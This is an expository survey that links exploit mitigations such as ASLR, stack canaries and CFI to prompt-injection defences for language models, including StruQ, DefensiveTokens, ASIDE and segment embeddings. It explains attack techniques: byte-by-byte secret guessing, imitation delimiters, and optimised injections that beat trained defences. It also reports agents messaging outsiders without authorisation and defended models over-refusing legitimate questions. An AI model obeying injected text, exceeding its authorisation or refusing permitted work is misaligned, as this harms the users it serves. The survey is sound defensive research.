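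In the model that Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues (2017) present in *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks*, an attacker who learns λ bits of an n-bit secret has only n − λ bits left to guess. A leaked address from one area of memory can reveal part of an address in another. On Linux, *The Illusion of Randomness* found that the distance between a program's code and its heap had only 13 bits of entropy. A leaked heap address therefore reduces the search for the code from 28.8 bits to 13, which takes less than half a minute at 300 attempts a second.

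In *HAVE* (2026), an exploit based on an ordinary stack overflow failed in all 100 trials against full randomisation, but an exploit that first used a bug to read an address from the stack still succeeded about a third of the time. *HAVE* calls even the first result "a probabilistic certificate, not a deterministic guarantee", because 100 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.7%.

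Blackwell, Becker and Clark (2025) argue in *NIFuzz* that people often overlook or downplay bugs that only disclose information, which can look minor beside bugs that let an attacker overwrite memory. They built a tool that estimates how much information a program leaks. Shacham and colleagues had already noted that frequent re-randomisation limits how long anything an attacker has learned stays useful, though it adds at most one bit of security against blind guessing.

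An attacker may not even need a bug that prints an address. When Oikonomopoulos, Athanasopoulos and colleagues wrote *Poking Holes in Information Hiding*, researchers no longer considered ASLR a strong defence on its own, but several newer defences still relied on it to hide a shadow stack or a table of code pointers in a vast address space. These defences removed every pointer to the hidden region, so an attacker who could read memory would still have to search blindly and cause crashes. Oikonomopoulos and colleagues located the region by measuring the empty space around it. In many server programs, an attacker can influence how much memory the program requests and see whether the request succeeds. The result shows whether the largest gap is bigger or smaller than the amount requested, and a failed request need not crash the program. Each result can halve the remaining range, so a few dozen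 requests can replace hundreds of millions of blind guesses.

### Stack canaries

A stack canary is a secret value that a program places beside a return address to reveal whether something has overwritten it. In *StackGuard*, Cowan, Pu and colleagues built this check into a compiler in 1998 and named it after the canaries that Welsh miners used. When a function starts, it places the canary between its variables and the return address. An ordinary overflow writes bytes in order, so it must overwrite the canary before it reaches the return address. The function checks the canary just before it returns. If the value has changed, the program stops, because there is no way to know what else the overflow has damaged.

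StackGuard chooses its canaries at random each time the program starts, because an attacker who knows the canary can write the same value back and pass the check. Cowan and colleagues recompiled several vulnerable programs with StackGuard and ran existing exploits against them, and every exploit failed. One exploit changed a function pointer instead of a return address, and they attributed its failure to luck, since it failed only because adding canaries had shifted the stack layout. A canary also doesn't protect a variable that sits between the buffer and the canary, such as a flag for whether the user is an administrator.

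A secret such as a canary can be much weaker than its length suggests. A four-byte canary has about 4.3 billion possible values, but as Ochoa and colleagues explain, an overflow can stop after changing just the first byte. The program crashes if that byte is wrong and carries on if it is right, so the attacker can guess the canary one byte at a time. With 256 possible values per byte, this takes at most 1,024 attempts in total.

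Guessing the canary one byte at a time only works if the canary stays the same between attempts. If it changes each time, an attacker who has found the first byte has to start again. The earlier result, that re-randomising adds at most one bit, assumes that a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. Where a wrong guess can be partly right, redrawing the secret adds far more protection. For a four-byte canary, it raises the number of attempts needed from about a thousand to billions.

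### Instruction-set randomisation

*Countering Code-Injection Attacks With Instruction-Set Randomization* (Kc, Keromytis and Prevelakis, 2003) describes another defence, which encodes each program's machine code with its own secret key. The processor decodes every instruction just before executing it. The program's own instructions decode correctly, but code injected by an attacker who did not encode it with the right key decodes to nonsense and soon causes a crash.

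Ordinary processors had no such decoding step, so Kc and colleagues tested the idea on a processor emulated in software. File transfers took 39 seconds instead of 29, but a purely computational task took 93 seconds instead of a third of a second. Most of that slowdown came from the emulation, and they expected a modified chip to avoid it.

They also applied the idea to Perl, whose programs are written as text. Their tool added the same secret nine-digit number to the end of every keyword, operator and function call in a script, and they changed the Perl interpreter to accept only those with the number. An attacker's code lacks the number, so the interpreter rejects it. In preliminary measurements, this did not slow the scripts down. Kc and colleagues proposed the same treatment for database commands, as a defence against SQL injection. Of the defences for conventional software described here,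 this tagging is the closest to putting random separators in a language model's prompt, although the interpreter is ordinary software that rejects an untagged command every time.

The secret number can still leak through the interpreter's error messages, which might quote a line of the script that contains it. Kc and colleagues therefore warned developers to hide these messages from remote users. The machine-code version has a weakness like the canary's. Ochoa and colleagues describe an attack that used short instructions to guess a 32-bit key one byte at a time.

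Instruction-set randomisation also does nothing against return-to-libc and other forms of code reuse, since the program's own code always decodes correctly. Kc and colleagues therefore suggested combining it with a randomised layout. Once non-executable data became common, instruction-set randomisation added little protection against injected code, and attackers had turned to code reuse anyway. *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption* gives this as the reason the technique lost its appeal, and tries to revive it by also using encryption to hide a program's layout and restrict its control flow.

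### When the attacker knows everything

Ochoa and colleagues class ASLR, canaries and instruction-set randomisation as probabilistic defences and CFI as a non-probabilistic one. The difference is clearest against an attacker who controls all of a program's data memory, as the 2005 CFI paper assumes. Even if that attacker knows the control-flow graph, every label and the location of every check, a jump that leaves the graph will still fail.

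The same attacker defeats ASLR at the first attempt by reading one return address from the stack and calculating the other addresses from it. A canary also fails, because the attacker can read it and write it back. Instruction-set randomisation keeps its key in a part of the processor that the program cannot read, but Kc and colleagues conceded that an attacker with access to the encoded program could work out the key. They designed it only to stop attackers who reach a server from outside.

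Secrecy is not sufficient either, because an attacker who can keep guessing will eventually find any secret of limited length. Failed guesses must carry a penalty, such as a crash that somebody notices, a delay or the loss of what the attacker has learned so far. Apache's child processes allowed repeated guesses with almost no penalty, so 16 bits of randomness lasted less than four minutes. CFI blocks a jump that the graph excludes, however many times the attacker tries it.

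However, CFI's guarantee is narrower. It doesn't cover attacks that stay within the control-flow graph, whereas ASLR can obstruct any attack that needs an address, including one that only changes data. Operating systems use both, and each can stop some attacks that the other would miss.

Two of the designs described above reduce the defender's dependence on secrecy but add overhead. StackGuard has a second mode that makes return addresses read-only while a function is running. This mode needs no secret but is much slower, so Cowan and colleagues proposed running programs with canaries until an attack occurs and then restarting them in the stricter mode. Ochoa and colleagues proposed giving the same input to two copies of a program with different secrets. If an exploit has to contain the right secret, it cannot be right for both copies, so their outputs will differ and the system can stop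 before replying. In their model this works even if the attacker knows both secrets. They acknowledged that running everything twice might add more overhead than a defence that needed no secret, and that an attacker might use one copy to disable the check on the other.

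## Whether a language model can keep data from acting as instructions

CFI's guarantee for compiled programs depends on unique labels, non-writable code and non-executable data. Whether a language model can offer anything similar depends on what happens to the prompt during a model call, the computation that produces one token.

Most current language models are transformers, which replace each token with an embedding, a list of numbers from a fixed table. The word "send" therefore starts out as the same numbers in a developer's rule and in a stranger's email. A series of layers then turns the embeddings into hidden states, which reflect each token's context as well as the token itself. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on earlier positions, weighting some more than others. The hidden state at the last position determines the next token.

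### Code, labels and non-executable data in a prompt

It isn't obvious what counts as code in a language model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) defines instructions as what determines which function the model carries out, and data as the input to that function. This is more practical than the most literal definition, which treats the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as the code. An email doesn't change the weights during a call, so under that definition no injection ever happens. A processor fetches an instruction before executing it, but a language model has no similar step that marks when a sentence in a prompt becomes an instruction. An outside observer can usually tell only from the output.

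If we treat the developer's instructions as the code, they are non-writable in a narrow sense. The hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an email that comes after the system prompt cannot change the hidden states computed for the system prompt. But the hidden state at the last position depends on both the system prompt and the email, so the email can add a competing rule without overwriting the developer's.

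CFI's unique labels are harder to imitate. A developer can reserve a special token to mark where a tool's output begins, and have the software remove that token from untrusted text. The label is then unique in the token sequence, but the model may respond to other text in the same way.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model distinguishes roles by the tags around a text or by the text's style. They wrapped identical passages of web text in system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool output tags, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from the model's hidden states. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The probe classified the model's private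 reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when the tags were correct and 83% when there were none. The average was still 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as the user's message, so the style of the text outweighed its tag.

This confusion also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest measured confusion to 70% at the highest. A linear probe detects only one way a model might encode the source of a text, so the true tag could still be recorded elsewhere in the hidden states. But if this encoding guides what the model does, an attacker can succeed with an approximation of the label, which CFI's check for 17 would reject.

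A language model has no counterpart to non-executable data. A processor loads data and fetches instructions in separate operations, and the hardware bit blocks instruction fetches while allowing data loads. A transformer uses attention for both. If a developer blocked all attention to an email, the email could not steer the model, but the model could not summarise it either. David C observes that nothing in the model enforces a distinction between instructions and data. Models do learn a partial one, however. In the tests for *ASIDE*, probes could reliably tell instruction tokens from data tokens in conventional models after several layers.

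### The inseparability theorem

In June 2026, Dewank Pant, Shruti Lohani and Avijit Kumar stated the lack of separation between instructions and data as an impossibility theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They consider a model that receives a trusted text s followed by an untrusted text u. The model's outputs include control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory.

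Trusted and untrusted text share an embedding table. They use largely the same words, and each word has one embedding. In a comparison of a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user messages, using the tokenisers of three model families (a tokeniser is the software that divides text into tokens), between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages. The embedding alone does not show which source such a token came from.

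The security property they want is semantic-faithful control. Write C(s, u) for the probabilities that the model gives to each control decision, and u ≡ u′ if two untrusted texts have the same meaning for the task. The property requires that, for every s, u and u′,

if u ≡ u′, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

The model is allowed to respond to what a text means, so it may refuse a harmful request and grant a harmless one. But it must be exactly as likely to refuse a request in plain English as the same request with odd characters substituted or a meaningless string added at the end. Existing models do not meet this requirement, since earlier researchers had found meaningless suffixes that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

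The next step concerns how well anyone could recover the origin of a piece of text from the model's internal numbers. Suppose that trusted and untrusted samples are equally common. The lowest possible error rate is then

P = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of numbers that trusted text produces and the distribution that untrusted text produces. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same value. The best guess is wrong half the time at TV = 0 and 5% of the time (½ × 0.1) at TV = 0.9. The error reaches zero only at TV = 1. This relationship between TV and error is a standard result in statistics, and the theorem's contribution is to apply it to embeddings and hidden states.

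Pant and colleagues then trace a path from the untrusted text to the control decisions. In each layer, attention updates the position where the model makes its decision by adding up contributions from the other positions:

update = Σ (trusted positions) aⱼvⱼ + Σ (untrusted positions) aⱼvⱼ

Here aⱼ is the attention weight on position j, and vⱼ is the information taken from that position. If the untrusted positions have any weight, their content enters the calculation that produces the decision. A model that gave them no weight could not use the email or web page it was supposed to work on.

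The last premise is that people can write the same request in an unlimited, or at least enormous, number of ways, while training covers a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on the training examples therefore does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. From this and the earlier premises, the paper concludes that no mechanism working only within the shared computation can guarantee semantic-faithful control for every input. It adds that partial defences are still worth having and that some work better than others.

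### Where the proof is weaker than its conclusion

The proof shows that trusted and untrusted text overlap as raw embeddings. But control decisions depend on hidden states in later layers, after context has changed those embeddings, and the paper assumes without proof that the two distributions overlap there too.

The paper supports this with a measurement on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare 300 samples from system prompts with 300 from user messages. The distance was 0.61 at the start, rose to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at layer 31. The paper presents this as evidence that the model partly separates the two kinds of text and then loses some of that separation. However, this measure cannot establish overlap, because two sets of points that do not overlap still get a low score if they lie close together. System prompts and user messages also differ in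 subject and style, so part of the distance may be unrelated to trust.

However, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers with random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts give different hidden states at the last position with probability one. The paper reports no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states.

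If software always puts the trusted text first and ends it with a reserved token that cannot occur in untrusted text, every token's origin can be determined from the tokens before it. Those tokens can be recovered from each hidden state, so the origin can be too, and in principle, with exact numbers, TV is 1 and P is 0. Pant and colleagues point out that many systems compress hidden states to save memory, which can reduce TV but never increase it. The difference between two states can also be too small to affect the next token.

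Even when a model's internal representations clearly distinguish data from instructions, the model may still follow instructions contained in the data. *ASIDE* tests a design that alters the embeddings of data tokens. With this change, a probe could tell data from instructions with 100% accuracy from the first layer on. Averaged across models, attack success rates fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests but only from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

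The theorem depends mostly on the point about finite training, which supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws in its final step. The paper shows that training on examples does not guarantee the property for an unseen encoding, then concludes that the property fails for that encoding, which doesn't follow. For example, a model that refused every tool call and every other request, whatever it read, would satisfy the equation, though it would be useless. It would be safer to claim only that examples alone can never certify a model that has no other enforcement built in. That claim is correct, but it nearly repeats one of the theorem's premises.

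Semantic-faithful control is also a poor fit for prompt injection, although it is described as a minimum requirement for agents. It tests whether a model responds consistently to a request however the request is written, and a model can consistently obey an attacker. If a web page asks the agent in plain English to email its summary to a stranger, a model that complies, and would also comply had the request been in French or scrambled characters, satisfies the property. A model that carries out a harmless request in English but refuses it in a rare encoding violates the property without doing any damage.

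The paper's own behavioural test of five known injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B illustrates the gap. Both models refused every time, but the injected text changed the length and wording of their refusals. The paper acknowledges that this change is only a sign that untrusted text reaches the calculation, not a violation of its property.

Ruling out a perfect guarantee does not set a minimum failure rate. The 5% in the example above is the error in guessing where one piece of text came from, and an attack might succeed much more or much less often than that. Pant and colleagues expect the error to approach 50% as an attacker spends more effort on imitating trusted text, but they say they have not proved it. Cryptographers count an imperfect system as secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible advantage, as Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026)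 explain in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. The inseparability theorem doesn't rule out a bound like that for a language model, though a low success rate on a fixed set of tests doesn't establish one either. An attacker who can easily retry will eventually succeed even if each attempt has only a small chance, as the attack on Apache's 16-bit secret showed.

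### Architectures that the theorem exempts

Pant and colleagues list three kinds of design to which their result does not apply. The first processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders that interact only through a restricted interface. The second uses hard attention masks, which set the attention weight from untrusted positions to exactly zero wherever the model computes a control decision. The third leaves control decisions to an external policy engine, conventional software that the model's hidden states do not directly control.

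A hard mask would come closest to non-executable data. The model could read an email while writing a summary but not while choosing a tool. This would guarantee that the email could not directly influence the choice of tool, but it would also prevent the agent from deciding to look up a flight after reading about it in an email. The agent would also have to keep the summary out of later decisions, since it may repeat an attacker's text.

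The theorem also excludes designs that attach a permanent tag to every token, provided that the tag survives all layers and nothing in the input can alter it. The paper cites *ASIDE* as an early example, but *ASIDE* only partly meets this condition. Software assigns the roles, so an attacker cannot forge them by typing a delimiter, but whether the model uses the distinction after the first step depends on its training. The attack success rates above show that a design can fall outside the theorem and still be vulnerable to injection.

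### How far the comparison with computer memory goes

The table below shows how Pant and colleagues match the parts of a conventional computer to those of a transformer. The perplexity filter in the sixth row rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability.

| Conventional computer | Transformer |
| --- | --- |
| Shared memory for code and data | Shared embedding space for instructions and data |
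| Program counter | Attention mechanism |
| Machine instruction | Token in the system prompt |
| User data in memory | Embedding of user input |
| Buffer overflow exploit | Prompt injection attack |
| Stack canary or ASLR | Guardrail classifier or perplexity filter |
| Non-executable data, enforced by hardware | Architectural separation (proposed) |
| Memory-safe languages | "Semantically safe" representations (an open problem) |

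They call this an isomorphism, which normally means an exact correspondence, but the second row is the least exact. A program counter points to one instruction at a time, whereas attention spreads its weight over many positions at once and recomputes those weights in every layer, so no single token is the one being executed. There is no jump to check, and it's unclear what a graph of permitted jumps would look like. An agent does have something like a program counter, but it is outside the transformer, in the software that runs tool calls one after another.

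The row that matches canaries and ASLR with guardrail classifiers is also loose. Canaries and ASLR depend on a random secret, while a guardrail classifier judges from the content whether a text looks hostile, which makes it closer to a virus scanner. The match between shared memory and shared embeddings is better, except that prompt injection, unlike a memory attack, doesn't need a bug.

### Measuring separation

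A different line of work asks how well existing models separate instructions from data. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, gave the first formal measure. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task s, some data d and an extra instruction x, which they call a probe. The separation score is

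sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures the difference between the model's output when the probe is in the data (the first term) and its output when the probe is among the instructions (the second term). E averages this difference over many examples. A model that just joined its two inputs would behave the same in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, because the range of possible outputs is too large. The researchers therefore used probes whose answers are easy to detect in the output. In one example, the model must judge whether a business text is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" should appear in the output only if the model answered the probe. Among the probes that the model answers when they are given as instructions, the practical score is the share it leaves unanswered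 when they are placed in the data.

On 9,160 such examples, nine models from 2024 or earlier scored between 13.3% and 73.2% when the researchers put the task in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Larger or newer models often scored lower than others in the same family, perhaps because they were better at doing two things at once. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, but GPT-4 still answered hundreds of probes it should have treated as data. It had also helped to generate the examples. Further training raised the average score of the seven models with public weights from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the average share of probes they carried out when they were supposed to fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

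The probes are plainly worded instructions in the data, the case that semantic-faithful control leaves out. But the score is an average over harmless probes not designed to beat a particular model. A score of 95% may be a poor guide to how the model handles an adaptive attack, in which the attacker looks for the other 5%.

A model can also score well even though its output has become worse. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, from the University of Illinois, describes a model translating product reviews, one of which contains a planted instruction. The model can obey the instruction, translate it with everything else, or leave it out. Only translating it is correct, but measures of attack success give equal credit for leaving it out. So does the practical version of the separation score, which only checks whether the telltale word is missing. A model could do well on it by learning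 to delete anything that looks like an instruction, including text it should translate.

### Limits that separation would not remove

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) examines wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. It treats prompts as points in a continuous space, each with a danger score, and calls a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold. It proves that no wrapper can make every prompt safe if it also leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly. A series of safe prompts can converge on a prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold, and which is therefore not safe. The wrapper leaves every prompt in the series unchanged, so it must leave that one unchanged too, because it treats similar prompts similarly.

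The proof was checked by computer in Lean, so the reasoning is sound, but its conditions are narrow. A prompt exactly at the threshold is a mild failure, and showing that clearly unsafe prompts also get through requires a further assumption about how steeply the danger score rises. Real filters can avoid the result by rejecting a prompt outright. The paper states that the result doesn't cover changes to a model's training or architecture, so it neither supports nor weakens the inseparability theorem.

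Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that separating data from instructions is the right goal. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that ignored everything in such emails would also ignore genuine approvals.

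One limit on defending an agent doesn't depend on how the model works. If two refund requests look identical to the agent, but the approval is real in one and invented by an attacker in the other, the agent has to treat them alike. If it pays the honest claimant with probability p, it also pays the attacker with probability p, and it turns down the honest claimant with probability 1 − p. The two error rates always add up to one, so reducing either raises the other. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not help, and neither would an external policy engine working from the same information.

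Their experiments suggest that current models have trouble with this sort of judgement even without an attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's message combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised request to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

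The argument does not establish that such indistinguishable pairs always exist, because that depends on what the agent can check. If the agent can ask the user, consult the company's records or verify a cryptographic signature on the approval, it can tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this but expect each method of checking to cover only some of the claims an attacker could invent.

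## Marking trusted and untrusted text for the model

In CFI, ordinary code keeps the labels unique and checks them before each computed jump. Several defences against prompt injection label text to show the model which parts are the developer's instructions and which are data. Ordinary code can make these labels very hard to forge, but in most of the designs only the model reads them, and no code stops it from following instructions in text labelled as data.

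### StruQ's delimiters and filter

The usual defence against SQL injection is the prepared statement, in which a program gives the database a command template and a user's text as two separate arguments. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security 2025) proposed that developers call language models in the same way, with the instruction in one argument and the data in another. The model still takes a single sequence of tokens, so conventional software called the front-end joins the two.

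The front-end marks the start of the instruction, the data and the response with delimiters made of tokens reserved for this purpose. Before joining the parts, it deletes anything in the data that would turn into a reserved token. It repeats this until nothing changes, because deleting one reserved token can join the two halves of another. It also deletes pairs of hash marks, since imitation delimiters made from them had some success in early tests.

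The model then has to learn what the delimiters mean. Chen and colleagues trained models that had not yet been taught to follow instructions on a standard collection of instructions, data and good responses. They left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, wherever an example included data, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data, sometimes after a fake reply and imitation delimiters. The correct response always answered the original instruction. Because the added instructions came from the same collection as the real ones, the researchers expected the model to learn to ignore them based on their position rather than their subject or wording.

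They tested the result on 208 tasks, mostly with an injected instruction to print a fixed word. The table gives success rates for some of the attacks.

| Attack | Llama 7B, undefended | Llama 7B, StruQ | Mistral 7B, undefended | Mistral 7B, StruQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain extra instruction | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Imitation of the prompt's format, with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
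| Text that another language model refined for each task | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised with access to the model's weights | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ had little effect on the models' usefulness. A judging model chose the Llama model's answers over those of an older reference model 67.2% of the time without StruQ and 67.6% with it. For Mistral, the figure fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

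### A label that nobody can forge and nobody enforces

The zeros in the table's second row depend on the filter. According to Chen and colleagues, an attack with the real delimiters would work against the trained model if the filter didn't delete those delimiters. They also tried near copies, such as delimiters with a spelling mistake. The filter let most of these through, but training kept the attacks' success rate at 1% or less.

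The filter therefore serves the same purpose as CFI's unique IDs. It is ordinary code that applies the same rule to any input and, unlike a random separator, does not depend on a secret. The attacker in StruQ's threat model knows the prompt and its format, but still cannot get a reserved token into the data. An earlier scheme, BIPIA, also used special delimiters and training but had no such filter. In StruQ's tests, an attack that copied BIPIA's delimiters succeeded 23% of the time, though the missing filter may not be the only reason, because the two schemes also used different training data.

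StruQ has no equivalent of the comparison that CFI makes before a jump. If an instruction comes after the marker for data, training only makes the model likely to ignore it. The optimised attacks in the last row did not need to forge a label, yet the model followed the injected instruction more than half the time, where a program protected by CFI would have stopped. This illustrates the inseparability theorem's most defensible point, that good behaviour on a finite set of training examples doesn't guarantee it on others. *LocalAlign* (2026) makes the related criticism that StruQ and its successors train on injections built from templates or designed by hand, and proposes training on harder ones.

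The front-end also needs a way to distinguish trusted from untrusted text. This is easy when a program calls a model to summarise a file, but Chen and colleagues doubt that chatbot users would mark which parts of their messages are data. OpenAI's more general version, the instruction hierarchy, ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. OpenAI trained its 2024 model GPT-4o mini to follow this ranking.

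### DefensiveTokens

StruQ changes the model itself, so everyone who uses that model gets the defended version. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that each developer can switch on or off. It places five new tokens at the start of the prompt. Each token is an embedding with no corresponding word, and the five embeddings contain about 20,000 numbers in total for a typical model in the study. The researchers trained these numbers on the kind of examples StruQ uses and left the model's weights unchanged, which took an hour on four data-centre processors. A developer who omits the tokens gets the original model.

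The table shows their results, averaged over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first three rows are attack success rates. The last row shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a version of GPT-4.

| Test | No defence | Written reminder of the task | DefensiveTokens | Retraining with StruQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written injections (31,000 examples) | 27.0% | 11.0% | 0.24% | 0.20% |
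| Optimised injections | 95.2% | 99.8% | 48.8% | 28.8% |
| Injections that ask for a tool call | 26.6% | 12.8% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Usefulness | 29.8% | 29.9% | 29.7% | 28.1% |

Against hand-written attacks, five tokens optimised for the start of the prompt worked almost as well as retraining the whole model, with no measurable loss of usefulness. They worked less well on tool calls, which matter most for agents. They also did worse than average on Qwen2.5-7B, where 15.8% of the hand-written attacks still succeeded. When the researchers optimised five tokens for the end of the prompt instead, no hand-written attack succeeded against Llama 3.1, but its usefulness score fell from 29% to 5%.

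The embeddings of the five new tokens are over 100 times larger than those of ordinary words, measured by the sum of their absolute values. The researchers take this as a hint that no written warning could have the same effect. The tokens make the model more likely to follow the role markers already in the prompt. They don't mark where any piece of text came from, so the model still performs the check. Their effect doesn't depend on secrecy, since the attacker in these tests knew the embeddings.

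### Changing the embedding of every token

Delimiters mark only the boundaries between parts of a prompt. In a long document, the last paragraph may be thousands of tokens away from the marker that identifies it as data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, therefore put the role into every token. If a token x has role h, the model receives

E_token[x] + E_role[h]

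The first term is the usual embedding. The second is one of four learned lists of numbers, one each for system instructions, user instructions, data and the model's own output. Software sets the role according to the text's source, as in *ASIDE*. The model learns these lists during its ordinary training on instructions, and they are tiny compared with the rest of the model.

In a test on Llama 2 13B trained without injections, segment embeddings reduced the average attack success rate from 49.4% with delimiters alone to 33.7%. When trained with injections, both versions stopped nearly all attacks of the kind they had trained on, but success rates rose to 17.1% with delimiters and 9.7% with segment embeddings when the attacker's text appeared at both the beginning and the end of the data. Usefulness scores differed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

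*ASIDE* rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding something to them. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The rotation adds no parameters to train, and it preserves the distances between data words, so the model can reuse much of what it has learned about them. Zverev and colleagues trained six models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of injection. Their separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of the same models given delimiters and a written explanation of which part was instructions and which was data. Usefulness hardly changed, except that Mistral 7B scored lower on one of the two measures.

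The benefit varied widely between models. On one set of StruQ-style attacks, the success rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. A further experiment confirmed that the rotation itself has an effect. When the researchers gave the tokens of a planted instruction their normal embeddings and changed nothing else, the model carried out the instruction almost twice as often. The mark is useful because it makes the model less likely to obey planted instructions, but it doesn't rule out obedience the way a processor's non-executable bit blocks execution.

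Zverev and colleagues also retested segment embeddings and found almost no benefit over their baseline. On Llama 2 13B, for example, attack success fell only from 45.3% to 44.2%, whereas Wu and colleagues had measured a 16-point drop on the same model with a similar test. The written explanation in the newer baseline may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that the added signal fades. A probe identified data tokens perfectly in the first layer, but in later layers it did about as well as on a model without segment embeddings.

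### What the trained models had learned

A model that ignores injected instructions may be responding to their label or to something else the training examples shared. To test which, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained GPT-3.5 on data that followed the published description of OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. They gave it system prompts with rules about when to refuse, then added a sentence telling the model to disregard those rules. That sentence should have no effect in the user's message, but it should have some effect in the system prompt, because there it comes from the developer.

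The original model refused 100% of requests when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system prompt. The trained model refused 99.8% and 99.2%, respectively. Training had made the model less sensitive to the source of the sentence, apparently because the model had learned to react to the wording.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B without any attacks, so that it could not memorise what they look like, but it learned other shortcuts. When they swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, its answers stayed largely the same, because it was recognising instructions by the type of task. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed that, but the new model relied on how close text was to the start of the prompt. On a simple password-checking test, putting a few harmless general sentences before the developer's main instruction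 reduced its accuracy from 100% to below 50%. They expect anyone who patches shortcuts one at a time to keep finding new ones. They had more success widening the gap between the position numbers of system and user text, which gives the model a stronger signal of where one ends and the other begins.

The extra instruction always comes last in StruQ's training examples, so a model could learn the shortcut of ignoring whatever comes last. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On general-knowledge questions, a Llama 3 model with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The figures were 0.5% and 4% for the undefended model, and 3.5% and 34% with SecAlign, a later method that also trains the model away from the answer the attacker wanted. Li and colleagues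 interpret this as a bias against later text. That interpretation holds only if both questions are in the part of the prompt that the model should obey, since StruQ is supposed to ignore an extra question in the data. They also found that adding a single word common in attacks to an otherwise harmless prompt could raise refusals by up to 50%.

StruQ and SecAlign also reduced usefulness more than the original papers reported. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared defended versions of Llama 3 8B with the undefended model rather than with an older, weaker one. A judge should have preferred each defended model's answers about half the time if the defence had not reduced their quality, but it preferred StruQ's 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy dropped from 45% to 35% with StruQ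 and to 34% with SecAlign.

The same evaluation replaced the single injected phrase of the original tests with a wide range of tasks. It scored attacks from 0 to 1 by how well the model completed the attacker's task. Hand-written attacks scored between 0.03 and 0.14 against the two defences and about 0.5 against the undefended model, so training still helped a lot. But optimised attacks scored at least 0.80 against StruQ, where the earlier evaluation had reported 0.04. Those figures come from only 25 to 50 examples per test. GPT-4o mini, with its instruction hierarchy, did worse than either defence on hand-written attacks, which scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two sets of tasks.

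In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested segment embeddings and Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, on four models. Indirect injections meant to divert the model from its task succeeded 88% of the time without a defence, 27% with segment embeddings and 14% with Meta-SecAlign. When the attacker blended the instruction into the surrounding text, the rates rose to 79% with segment embeddings and 29% with Meta-SecAlign. The paper promotes a rival method, in which the model writes down each instruction it finds and judges it before answering. Attacks succeeded against it 7% of the time on average and 12% when the instructions were blended in, but this method also relies on the model to do the checking. Researchers have often raised success rates further against defences of this general kind by using adaptive attacks.

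### Prompt Control-Flow Integrity

Conventional software can also act on the labels. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (PCFI; Alam, Islam and colleagues, March 2026) describes a gateway that inspects each request before passing it to the model. The model needs no retraining, so the gateway also works with models that developers can reach only through a company's interface.

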